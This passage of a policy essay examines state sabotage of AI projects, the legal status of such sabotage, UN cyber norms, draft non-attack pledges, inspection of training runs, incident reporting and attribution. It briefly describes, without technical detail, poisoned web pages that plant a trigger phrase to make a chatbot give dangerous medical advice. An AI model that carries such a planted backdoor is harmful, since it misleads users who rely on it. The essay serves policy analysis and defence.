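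Even if sabotage works, it is unclear why a state would give in to the threat of it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival has wrecked, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because the developer must divert money from research to protection. A threat aimed only at automated research might also steer developers towards safer methods.

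Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking China as the state that feels threatened. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can consider each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

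### Red lines and first strikes

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no single event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a developer could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Automated research, the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues favour, has this problem because humans will not stop contributing on any particular day. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that its early stages have arguably begun, because AI agents already do so much of the programming in AI development.

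Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. But everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas with AI the threatened state may be unsure whether the forbidden event has happened.

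They also suggest that early sabotage could show a rival which activities will provoke further attacks. This only works if the rival realises it has been sabotaged and can guess why. A planted error that makes a training run fail may look like a programmer's mistake.

Arnold worries most that both sides would try to strike first. If each expects an attack once it gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack before then. Mazarr quotes a warning he made earlier with Rehman and Mueller about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

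Hardening data centres does not solve this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might therefore advise developers not to aim for level 5, RAND's highest security level. That advice conflicts with efforts to protect model weights from theft, and would leave developers more exposed to criminals and foreign governments.

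Hendrycks and Khoja think rational states will escalate unless they cooperate. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country gains total power. He says most reports suggest that Chinese officials also see the competition as gradual. If he is right, countries have little reason to strike first, but also much less need for MAIM.

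Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that governments considered missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. The attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have weakened that taboo in wartime, but a peacetime strike by one nuclear power on another's AI project would still be a far larger step.

### Whether preventive sabotage could be lawful

Hendrycks and Khoja call the threat of sabotage self-defence because they regard the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor. The UN Charter, however, forbids the threat or use of force and allows force in self-defence only against an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may use force just before an attack that is clearly coming. The United States and Britain interpret this more broadly and consider, among other things, whether it may be the state's last chance to act.

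Even the broad interpretation of self-defence requires an attack to prevent. Training a model is not an attack, and the government training it may not have decided how to use it. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. A state would have a stronger claim if it had good evidence that its rival planned to use the new system to disable the state's nuclear forces, and if it had no other way to stop the rival.

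The Charter's ban on threats is a particular problem for MAIM, which is supposed to work through threats. If a missile strike on a training campus would be unlawful, then threatening to launch one unless the training stops is also unlawful.

Sabotage that falls short of force may still violate the rule of non-intervention. A state is free to decide its own AI policy, and MAIM is meant to coerce it into changing that policy. Britain could therefore call such sabotage unlawful even though it recognises no separate rule of sovereignty. Secret sabotage is harder to classify as coercion, because a government can't give in to pressure it hasn't noticed.

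The table assumes peacetime and no valid legal excuse.

| Step | Ban on force | Non-intervention | Norm (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on the project | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Secretly spoiling a training run | Probably no breach | Disputed | Doubtful if the site serves no public |
| Open cyberattack that ruins the chips | Possible breach | Probable breach | Arguable if the host has designated the site as critical |
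| Missile strike | Breach | Breach | Does not cover physical attacks |

International law would excuse some acts of sabotage as countermeasures if they responded to an earlier wrongful act, but no treaty forbids a state to build superintelligence, so there may be no such act. The sabotaging state could argue that a reckless project breaches the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, but it would have to show that the danger was real and that the host government had failed to take reasonable care. Countermeasures must also be proportionate, stop short of force and be reversible where possible. A state must normally ask the other to comply first, which would expose a covert operation.

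A state can plead necessity even if the target has done nothing wrong, but the act must be the only way to avert the peril. The plea fits the fear of losing control of an AI system better than the fear of a rival's success, because an uncontrolled system would threaten the host country too. However, a state cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the peril, so a state racing to build the same technology would have a weak case. Most lawyers also doubt that necessity can excuse the use of force. The Security Council could authorise an attack, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such a resolution.

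Norm (f) adds little to this, because it depends on the same rules. If the sabotage were a valid countermeasure, it would not breach the norm either. Even if it were unlawful, it would still be unclear whether the norm protects a training campus that does not yet serve the public.

The lack of public users matters much less under the binding bans on force and intervention, which protect a state whether its data centre serves millions of people or none. A saboteur could therefore break the law by wrecking a training run, yet still answer a complaint under norm (f) by arguing that the data centre did not serve the public. Putting data centres in remote areas would strengthen that argument, because fewer homes and hospitals would share their power supply.

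### Threatening costs against attackers

Threats can also deter attacks on AI developers. Deterring such attacks was the top priority in the July 2026 security agenda from RAND and Irregular. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic measures, if another state steals model weights or sabotages AI infrastructure. A detailed, mostly classified policy would guide officials, and a shorter public statement would warn adversaries without revealing the exact responses.

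They argue that an adversary might reasonably expect to get away with attacking the most advanced models, because private companies own them and the US government has never said how it would respond. Without a declared policy, the United States could end up retaliating after an attack that a warning would have prevented.

*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written after the Gulf strikes by Emily Harding of the Washington think tank CSIS, responds partly to a list of 29 technology targets in the Middle East published by an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Harding's proposal goes further: she wants the US government to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. The government would not name the companies, and would meet the first test of the policy with "decisive force". She also calls for faster intelligence sharing with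 the companies and suggests that the government could act as a backup insurer.

Sanctions and expulsions are usually lawful, so a state can threaten them without much legal difficulty. Threats of force are harder to justify. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on an American-owned ship under another country's flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. Likewise, American ownership of a data centre in the Emirates would probably not be enough to justify the United States using force to defend it, although the Emirates could ask for American help against an armed attack.

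Harding is deliberately vague about which companies are protected. This might discourage attacks on a wide range of firms, but a foreign government could attack a protected company without knowing it was protected. A state can instead publish what it protects and remain vague about how it would respond.

Threatened penalties will probably work best on a government that wants a commercial or military advantage. A government that believes a rival's AI will end its independence may accept almost any sanction to stop it. The United States would also find it hard to call sabotage of its own AI projects intolerable while reserving the right to sabotage China's.

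RAND researchers have proposed relying more on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry better able to survive an attack, without trying to slow AI down. Mazarr similarly recommends dispersing, concealing and defending AI facilities. Attackers have less reason to strike if they expect to achieve little. But concealment also makes it harder for a worried rival to confirm that nothing dangerous is happening inside the facilities.

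### Pledges, exceptions, limits and inspections

Instead of MAIM's threats of sabotage, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, and sees the pledges as a base for further measures. The promise would not address the weaker side's greatest fear, which is how the stronger side will behave once it has won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments may expect the United States to use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival, and may be tempted into preventive conflict.

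Delaney mentions that the United States could make restraint more believable by training its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. Washington may not want to accept this constraint, and Beijing would need a way to check that the safeguard was there.

A norm could instead ban sabotage except against projects that pose an imminent threat to other states. This might persuade governments that would reject an absolute ban. But each government would judge the threat for itself, and the most frightened would use the exception most freely. Drafters could reduce mistakes by requiring a public warning and a period of consultation before any attack, but this would also give the developer time to finish the model or move it.

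If states first agreed on what nobody may build, they would not have to rely on one another's judgement in this way. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set safeguards and monitor whether countries follow them. A separate agreement would allow only compliant countries to import the most advanced chips. This is a strong incentive because many steps in making these chips each depend on just one to three companies worldwide. MIRI likewise suggests moving the red line back to chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than automated research.

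Such limits are meant to make sabotage unnecessary, but they might also make some of it lawful. A state that secretly broke a binding agreement would commit a wrongful act, so a reversible cyber operation to pause its training run might qualify as a countermeasure. Belfield acknowledges that such an international system could take decades to build, as the nuclear one did, and that it would work much less well if developers learned to train leading models with far less computing power or on widely scattered chips.

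Any limit needs inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre's operator could show that it was not conducting a large training run. The operator would keep a log of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check part of it by rerunning some of the recorded jobs on machines that both sides trusted. They would then work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden run.

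If the limit is 10^26 operations, a threshold several governments have used, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a forbidden run would take about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days, just enough for one run. If inspectors can account for 60 million of those hours, the remaining 12 million are too few. But six sites with 12 million unexplained hours each would together have enough if they could train one model jointly.

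Slowing the connections between groups of chips could prevent the groups from training a model together. The chips in a group of 128, for example, might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger volume of updates that chips exchange during training. Operators could slow the connections with small changes to existing equipment and without showing inspectors their code, but inspectors would need physical access to the chips. Most other methods of preventing such training need years of research first.

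Inspectors looking for training runs could also miss an intelligence recursion. It would consist mostly of thousands of copies of finished models doing AI research at the same time by exchanging text and code, which the slow links are meant to allow. To detect it, inspectors would have to monitor how a developer uses its models as well as how it trains them. Confining the weights to closely watched sites would help, but that requires strong security, which some supporters of MAIM would prefer developers not to have.

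## Choosing between a new reading, a new norm and a treaty

Inspections that could replace threats of sabotage would need a detailed agreement between governments, but simpler commitments need much less. A government can say that an existing norm already protects data centres, ask others to accept a new norm, or ask them to sign a treaty. When more governments have to agree, the process tends to take longer and the text is likely to be vaguer.

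### Six forms of commitment

The quickest option is for a state to announce how it reads the existing norms. Vanuatu came close to this at the Global Mechanism's debate on norms on 21 July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it invited states to affirm that infrastructure for disaster preparedness and response "falls squarely within the protection these norms describe". Colombia asked governments to publish their positions on how specific norms apply. A state could announce how it reads the norms for data centres. This would tell other states in advance what it expects, but a government that read the norms differently could ignore the statement.

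UN guidance would put the backing of every member state behind the same reading. Experts took until 2021 to write the existing guidance, six years after the norms. Many delegations want to finish a draft checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms, and a paragraph on AI could be added to it. The previous working group could not agree on the checklist (Rupp, 2026, *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*).

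A twelfth norm is harder because states would have to accept a new expectation. A small group of experts wrote the first eleven in about a year. The working group that ended in July 2025 was open to all UN members and held 11 sessions, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN talks. It adopted none of the new norms that states proposed.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The UN General Assembly decided in 2019 to negotiate a convention on cybercrime and adopted it in 2024. The African Union adopted its Malabo Convention on cyber security in 2014, but the convention took effect only nine years later, once enough states had ratified it.

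Two rivals can agree faster. The United States and China reached their 2015 pledge on commercial espionage within a few months of Washington threatening sanctions. A group of like-minded states can also act quickly, but the governments most likely to attack the group's data centres would probably not be members.

| Form | Who must agree | How long a comparable step took | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
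| National reading of existing norms | One state | As long as it takes to write a statement | Fair warning to other governments |
| Added UN guidance | All UN members, by consensus | Six years from the norms to the 2021 guidance | A reading that any victim can cite |
| Twelfth norm | All UN members, by consensus | About a year in 2014–2015; none since | An expectation the present norms lack |
| Treaty | The states that join | Five years to adopt the cybercrime convention | Legal responsibility for a breach |
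| Pact between two rivals | Two states | Months in 2015 | Restraint between the states that fear each other most |
| Declaration by a willing group | The members of the group | Usually months | Quick support for a reading or a draft norm |

### How states have extended protection before

The 2015 norms do not name any sector as critical. In 2021, after attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, the UN experts wrote that the pandemic had heightened awareness of the need to protect health care, and they cited norms (f), (g) and (h) as ways to do so, without changing the norms' wording. A similar paragraph could mention data centres. But almost every government already considered hospitals essential, and none would admit to wanting to attack one. The precedent therefore supports protecting a cloud site that stores patient records much more than it supports protecting a campus used to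 train a new model.

The internet's "public core" is a closer precedent because it concerns technical systems that few people notice. The public core includes the systems that route traffic and translate website names into network addresses. In November 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and other experts, proposed a norm against substantially damaging it. A year later France included the idea in the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration that more than 50 governments supported at its launch. China and Russia did not join, and the United States joined only in 2021.

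The UN's 2021 guidance, which Chinese, Russian and American experts all accepted, says critical infrastructure may include systems essential to the "general availability or integrity of the Internet". The idea went from an unofficial proposal to agreed UN text in about three and a half years. The guidance is weaker than the proposal because it treats these systems as an example under norm (f) instead of giving them their own prohibition, so an attack on them breaches the norm only if it meets all of that norm's conditions.

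Drafters could look for a public core of AI. The best candidates are probably the open-source libraries that most developers use and the sites that distribute models. American and Chinese developers rely on many of the same libraries, so their governments share an interest in keeping those libraries sound, but not in protecting one company's unreleased model.

Submarine cables show the limits of relying on existing norms. Norm (f) applies to hackers who disable a cable's management system, but not to a ship that drags its anchor across a cable, because the ship is not using digital technology. Tonga's statement to the July session that these norms already address the sabotage of cables "squarely" is therefore true only of digital attacks. Older treaties deal with physical damage. An 1884 convention makes it an offence to break a cable deliberately or through negligence, but it does not restrict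 states at war.

In September 2024 the United States, the European Union and other states issued a joint statement on the security of undersea cables. It deals mostly with making cables more secure and resilient and with choosing trusted suppliers. A group of willing states may find it easier to agree on how to protect their own infrastructure than on which attacks they will give up.

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. Their leaders had reached an informal understanding in 1985, about five years before the agreement took effect in January 1991. The two governments have exchanged lists of their installations' locations every 1 January since 1992, and continued to do so after the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025.

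The agreement does not depend on trust or inspections. Each side can check the other's list against its own intelligence, and each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Both also know that bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the region. An attack on a data centre would not contaminate the attacker's own territory, so two AI rivals would have less reason to keep such a promise. Secrecy would be a weak objection to listing their largest campuses, since satellites can already see them.

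### How the Global Mechanism works

A proposal that needs every UN member's consent will most likely go through the Global Mechanism, which has no end date and works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, a plenary discusses threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. In the fifth year, a review conference reconsiders how the mechanism works. The first is due in 2030.

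Two thematic groups do more detailed work between plenaries. The first deals with specific security challenges, and UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes its subject as emerging threats and the effects of technological developments. The second deals with capacity-building. Their first meetings are due on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The groups can only make recommendations, so the mechanism could not adopt anything they propose on AI before the 2027 plenary.

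The two groups have little time, since they normally share one week each year. South Korea and Germany suggested ransomware and critical infrastructure as subjects, and South Africa asked the first group to discuss norms (f), (g) and (h). Rupp recommends that the EU seek two years of discussion on critical infrastructure, after which the group could move on to another challenge, such as supply chains. Under that plan, the group could discuss shutdowns of data centres in 2026 and 2027 but might not reach poisoned models until 2028.

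The mechanism decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state formally objects. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis by the EU-funded cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, says this gives every state a de facto veto. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, notes that UN bodies often apply consensus more flexibly than unanimity, but warns that a strict interpretation could slow the mechanism.

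States already disagree about what the consensus rule covers. Before the July session the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, chose the four diplomats to run the thematic groups. Germany considered this her prerogative. China objected that in nearly 30 years of UN talks on the subject nobody had appointed facilitators without consensus. It also said letting the chair pick the topics with the most support would turn consensus into "a certain kind of voting". López promised to preserve consensus but asked delegations not to make it "an endless negotiation over every word of an initial proposal", according to the United Nations transcript of the closing session.

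The General Assembly could avoid the veto by voting on a resolution. It did so in December 2018, when a Russian-sponsored resolution with its own list of 13 rules passed by 119 votes to 46. This led to two rival UN processes, and states later returned to the eleven norms that everyone had accepted. A majority could adopt a norm on AI within months, but a victim could hardly invoke it against a government that had voted no.

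#### Outside experts and the AI dialogue

The dispute over outside experts matters more for AI than for most subjects, because companies run the data centres and few diplomats have seen a training pipeline. By EU Cyber Direct's count, states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to join the mechanism. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Italy said it had drawn on contributions from four organisations that Russia had objected to. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), more than 30 organisations and experts called the number of objections unprecedented.

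The blocked organisations may still be able to speak to the thematic groups. These meet informally, and some delegations think this allows them to hear experts whom the plenary has excluded. Others want the same rules everywhere, because looser ones could cast doubt on the groups' work. China argued that states should first agree on the topics and then choose experts to match, "instead of having experts telling us what topics we should discuss". López plans a geographically balanced roster of specialists. A government that wants a developer or a cloud company to explain how model poisoning works should probably nominate several from different regions, so that the briefing can go ahead even if one is blocked.

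López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and so could connect two sets of talks that have mostly run separately. The AI dialogue could help define what counts as a model or a training pipeline, and leave restraint between states to the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct cautions that a shared chair does not guarantee this and that the talks may run in parallel. The opportunity may also be brief, because the mechanism's chair changes every two years.

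### Where governments stood in July 2026

China proposed new norms on four subjects: AI's effect on cybersecurity, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. In the previous working group, by contrast, it had objected that AI was outside the mandate. Its request on advanced models was mainly about guarding against the risks they create. A norm protecting the models themselves would fit under that request's heading, but China did not ask for one.

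Iran wanted new norms and asked López to compile every norm that states had proposed into a single draft, which delegations could negotiate alongside the checklist for the existing norms. Its own priorities were data security, the accountability of technology companies and the use of digital technology for sanctions. Iran argued that the mandate calls for both tasks and that only work on the existing norms had advanced. The complaint has some basis, because the mandate does allow additional norms. But if Iran made its agreement to the checklist conditional on a draft of new norms, it could also delay guidance on AI.

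Cuba called voluntary norms "an intermediary step" and asked for a legally binding instrument with permanent monitoring. Russia also pressed for binding agreements, according to NAIIS, a Russian information security association that took part in the preparatory talks. NAIIS wants these agreements to draw on Russia's proposed UN convention on information security, and argues that binding rules could help protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious hardware and software. Ukraine replied that Russia had breached the UN Charter even though it is binding.

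Brazil saw no conflict between carrying out the eleven existing norms and writing new ones, provided there was consensus. It thought the existing norms have lasted because their drafters focused on "actions rather than on specific technologies", which is a reason for caution about a norm on AI. A norm that prohibits secretly altering a model is likely to last longer than one that lists today's types of chips and data centres.

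Morocco said the list of norms should not be "set in stone", given the arrival of AI, but it also wanted states to carry out the existing ones. (In the UN's automatic transcript, the speaker refers to Bangladesh, although the chair had announced Morocco.) Armenia accepted that additional norms could develop over time. South Africa and the Philippines expected experience with the existing norms to show whether there were gaps.

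Many delegations prioritized implementing the existing norms, for different reasons. Botswana considered the eleven norms sufficient and said the debate over new ones mattered less to developing countries than their lack of technical capacity. Israel argued that states should first deal with poor compliance. Kiribati, which has about 220,000 people, said it had too few diplomats and experts to reopen what states had already agreed. It was willing to consider new norms at the review conference "on the evidence of experience".

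At the organisational session in March, the United States said it would not support any expansion of the mandate that implied "gaps in existing international law" or created new binding obligations, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Digital Watch also reported that in July 2025 the United States had joined France, Estonia and New Zealand in asking for passages that emphasised new norms to be deleted. In an earlier statement in the Cyber Policy Portal, the United States also favoured work on the existing norms and described them as norms for peacetime.

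Guidance on the existing norms fits these positions best among the forms that need every UN member's consent. Governments that want to implement the existing norms first could treat the guidance as part of that work. The United States would not have to admit a gap in the law, and China would get a discussion of AI. Russia and Cuba could accept the guidance as a step towards binding rules, although they might withhold support to get something in return. A twelfth norm would have to overcome objections from most Western and Pacific states, which probably will not happen before 2030.

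### What a treaty could add

In 2017 Microsoft called for a Digital Geneva Convention, under which states would promise not to attack technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure. The promise would have covered most AI data centres, whether or not a government had designated them as critical. States never opened negotiations on it. In 2023 Russia put forward a revised concept for a much broader convention on information security, which the EU and its partners strongly oppose.

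Pawlak and Géry (2024) make a narrower proposal in *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*. They argue that voluntary norms have had a negligible impact on attacks, and point out that norm (f), with its added conditions, offers less protection than general international law. Their treaty would mainly impose duties to secure infrastructure and to cooperate, which more governments might accept than a ban on attacks. For AI, such duties could include keeping backups that an intruder cannot erase and providing minimum security for model weights.

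If states did want a ban, Pawlak and Géry suggest defining it by an attack's effects on citizens and businesses rather than by its target. This would avoid much of the argument over whether an AI data centre is critical. A state that cut off patient records for a week would breach the treaty wherever those records were stored. But a ban based on effects would do little to protect a training campus that serves no users, and states would still have to agree on which effects to prohibit.

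Pawlak and Géry also respond to the fear that states would designate everything as critical. They argue that the cost discourages this, because a government must supervise the operators it designates and the operators must meet security standards. Their own example casts some doubt on this argument. Under the EU's 2016 security directive, most member states identified fewer than 500 operators of essential services, but Finland identified almost 11,000. The cost evidently did not stop Finland, though its long list does come with obligations.

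The main advantage of a treaty is that a breach would be unlawful in itself. Britain, which recognises no separate rule of sovereignty, would no longer need another legal basis to call the shutdown of a data centre unlawful. A treaty could also require consultations or send disputes to a court. Pawlak and Géry concede that the states most often associated with hostile operations might refuse to join a treaty with real means of settling disputes. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* counts it as a success that the talks on the Global Mechanism avoided negotiations on a binding treaty. A treaty among willing states is possible, but one that includes the United States, China and Russia looks unlikely for some years.

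### Three draft commitments

The drafts below give possible wording for a new reading, a new norm and a treaty. They are short because each extra clause is something else a delegation could object to.

**A new reading of norm (f).** "We understand norm (f) to protect data centres, and the AI models and software that run in them, where essential services in any State depend on them. Permanently erasing data or model weights counts as damage, even if the machines survive."

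One government could publish this reading now, and a group could later propose it as UN guidance. The words "in any State" protect a Ghanaian bank that depends on a data centre in Ireland. The reading's second sentence settles the doubt about erased data. A reading cannot remove norm (f)'s condition that the attack must violate international law, but a government could state which rule it thinks such an attack breaks. A joint statement would probably have to leave out the rule, because governments disagree about sovereignty.

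A new norm on model integrity could read: "States should not conduct or knowingly support covert tampering with an AI model made for the public or for essential services, or with the data, software or hardware behind it, if the tampering is meant to make the model fail or mislead users in another State."

Unlike a ban limited to hidden behaviour, this wording also covers poisoning that makes a model perform worse overall. Because of the words "made for", the norm covers a model before its release, but the victim would have to show what the attacker intended. The norm does not cover models that armed forces build for themselves.

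**A two-state pledge with a list of sites** could read: "Neither State will attack the data centres on the other's list, by digital or physical means, in peace or in war, or help anyone else to do so. Attacking a data centre includes altering or erasing the models and data in it. Each State will list only sites that its armed forces do not use, and will update its list every January."

The India–Pakistan agreement is the model for this draft. Pawlak and Géry mention a related 2023 proposal by the German Council on Foreign Relations, which urged states to sign bilateral declarations not to conduct cyber operations against selected infrastructure. The draft also covers physical attacks because a promise limited to hacking would leave the same buildings open to missiles. The ban on military use gives the other side a reason to keep the promise in war, but it would also exclude many commercial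 sites. An American cloud company would have to move its Pentagon work out of a building before the government could list that building.

The two governments would also have to decide whether to list training campuses. Anyone who wanted to keep the option of sabotaging a dangerous project would want them left off. The governments could begin with data centres that serve the public and leave the campuses for later talks. The lists should be short, because a list of thousands of buildings would be out of date within weeks.

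### Testing the drafts against four attacks

Suppose a commercial data centre runs the records of three hospitals and a popular chatbot. It has no military customers, and its government has put it on the list it exchanges with a rival. The rival then does one of four things:

- It hacks the cooling controls and shuts the site down for a week.
- It publishes web pages that teach the chatbot's next version to give dangerous medical advice when a certain phrase appears.
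- It copies the chatbot's weights without disrupting anything.
- It hits the building with a drone after war breaks out between the two countries.

| Attack | New reading of norm (f) | New norm on model integrity | Two-state pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Covered, if it also breaks a binding rule | Not covered | Covered |
| Poisoning | Doubtful until it impairs an essential service | Covered | Not covered, because the pages are outside the site |
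| Theft | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Wartime strike | Not covered, because a drone is not a digital attack | Not covered | Covered while the armed forces stay out of the site |

The reading and the pledge both cover the shutdown, but the pledge would be much easier for a victim to use. The victim would only have to prove that the site was on the list, without identifying a binding rule or proving that hospitals depended on the site. However, the reading protects far more places, including those in countries that no rival would ever offer a pledge.

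Only the new norm clearly covers the poisoning. The pledge would apply if hackers altered the chatbot's weights inside the building, but the poisoned web pages are on other people's servers and the developer collects them itself. Extending the pledge to everything a model learns from would make it cover the whole internet instead of a short list of buildings. Under the new reading, the victim would have to argue that the chatbot was itself an essential service, because the hospitals' records would still work.

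None of the drafts covers the theft. Adding the word "copying" to the pledge would formally fix this, but both intelligence services would then have to stop spying on some of the sites that interest them most, which could cause the whole agreement to fail. Two governments that want to limit theft would do better to negotiate those limits separately, starting with the security that each requires of its own developers.

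The drone strike shows how much the pledge depends on its ban on military use. If the army rented servers in the building during the war, the site would no longer qualify for the list, and the rival might attack without waiting for January. The two governments should therefore agree on how to remove a site from the list and how much warning to give, so that hospitals have time to move their records.

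Governments can pursue the drafts at the same time. One government could publish the reading before the 2027 plenary and invite others to join it, as supporters of the public core did before the UN took up their idea. A group of willing governments could declare the new norm first, then take it to the review conference in 2030. Washington and Beijing could discuss the pledge in their own AI dialogue, where no third country has a veto. They would need the consent of host governments before listing sites abroad, such as an American company's data centre in the Gulf.

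## Finding out who did it and making the norm hold

Each of the three drafts would restrain a state only if victims could notice an attack, work out who was responsible and respond. That is fairly easy after a drone strike, but an AI developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may notice and prefer not to tell anyone.

### Noticing an attack

Even a destructive attack can take months to understand. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked wind farms, solar farms and a heat and power plant in Poland. Investigators later found that a second plant had also been attacked that month. The inquiry took more than three months, according to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. The attackers had used a route through a private mobile network that investigators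 had not seen before.

The theft of a model leaves fainter traces, mainly in records of which accounts opened the files and how much data left the developer's network. A thief who sent out 20 gigabytes a day, little enough to pass for ordinary traffic, would need 100 days to copy a two-terabyte model. By then, a developer that deleted its network records after 90 days would have lost the first ten days of evidence, perhaps including how the thief got in.

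Poisoned web pages may leave no trace of an intrusion, because the developer collects the pages itself. To investigate, the developer would need to know which documents went into the training run and have copies from that time, since the attacker can change or delete the originals. A government has none of this material and depends on the developer to come forward.

### What developers must report

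California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, and their alteration or theft, among these incidents. But a California State Assembly analysis shows that such an incident counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Late amendments added this condition, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

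A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a leading model without its developer having to report the theft under that heading. If someone later used the copy to hurt people, the developer might have to report it, but by then it could be too late to trace who took it. Poisoned training data also fits the definition badly, because the developer's own engineers run the training that changes the weights, and it is debatable whether that counts as unauthorised modification.

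New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A shorter deadline helps if the incident is reportable and the developer knows about it.

The European Union has separate rules for models and for the facilities that run them. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and it defines these by their harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that sign the act's voluntary code of practice also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. Under NIS2, cloud and data centre companies must send national authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

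Drafters who want evidence for a norm should ask governments to require developers to report any confirmed theft or covert alteration of an advanced model's weights, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Developers may object that a leaked report would reveal their weaknesses. The agency that receives the report could keep it confidential, but it would need permission to pass technical details to other governments. Otherwise, a hospital in Ghana might keep using a model that officials in California already knew was corrupted.

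### How governments decide whom to blame

Under norm (b), states should weigh all the relevant information after an incident, but the norm sets no standard for how sure they must be before accusing anyone. A checklist from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, suggests that governments prepare a procedure in advance. Its guiding questions include whether the incident can be attributed, whether a formal accusation would be in the state's interest, and who should take part in the decision.

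The Council of the EU's *Revised Implementing Guidelines of the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox* (2023) distinguishes technical from political attribution. Technical attribution is an assessment of who carried out an attack, based on intelligence and technical evidence. Investigators compare the attacker's software, servers and working methods with those from earlier cases, and intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or reports from informants. Political attribution is a government's decision to assign responsibility, and each member state keeps the right to make that decision for itself.

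The procedure begins when a member state or the EU's diplomatic service raises an incident with the other governments. The EU's joint intelligence analysis unit briefs the governments, which may invite companies to contribute. Member states don't have to share what they know. Officials then discuss possible responses and whether to add a public or private accusation. Among other things, they weigh the risk of escalation, the effect on police and intelligence work, and the value of showing unity. The list of considerations does not include a standard of proof.

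If an AI developer were attacked, it would be an unusually important witness, but it would also have an interest in the outcome, as Anthropic did when it accused competitors of distillation. Before repeating the company's accusation, a government should have its own specialists or an independent laboratory examine the original logs. If the attack used poisoned web pages, investigators could check who registered and paid for the sites and when the text first appeared. This might identify a contractor without showing that a government had hired it.

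### Blaming Russia for the attack on Poland

The Polish case shows how these judgments combine. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. The hackers damaged control equipment where the farms connect to the grid. The grid operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept producing electricity. At the plant, security software blocked malware meant to wipe data there, and the heating stayed on.

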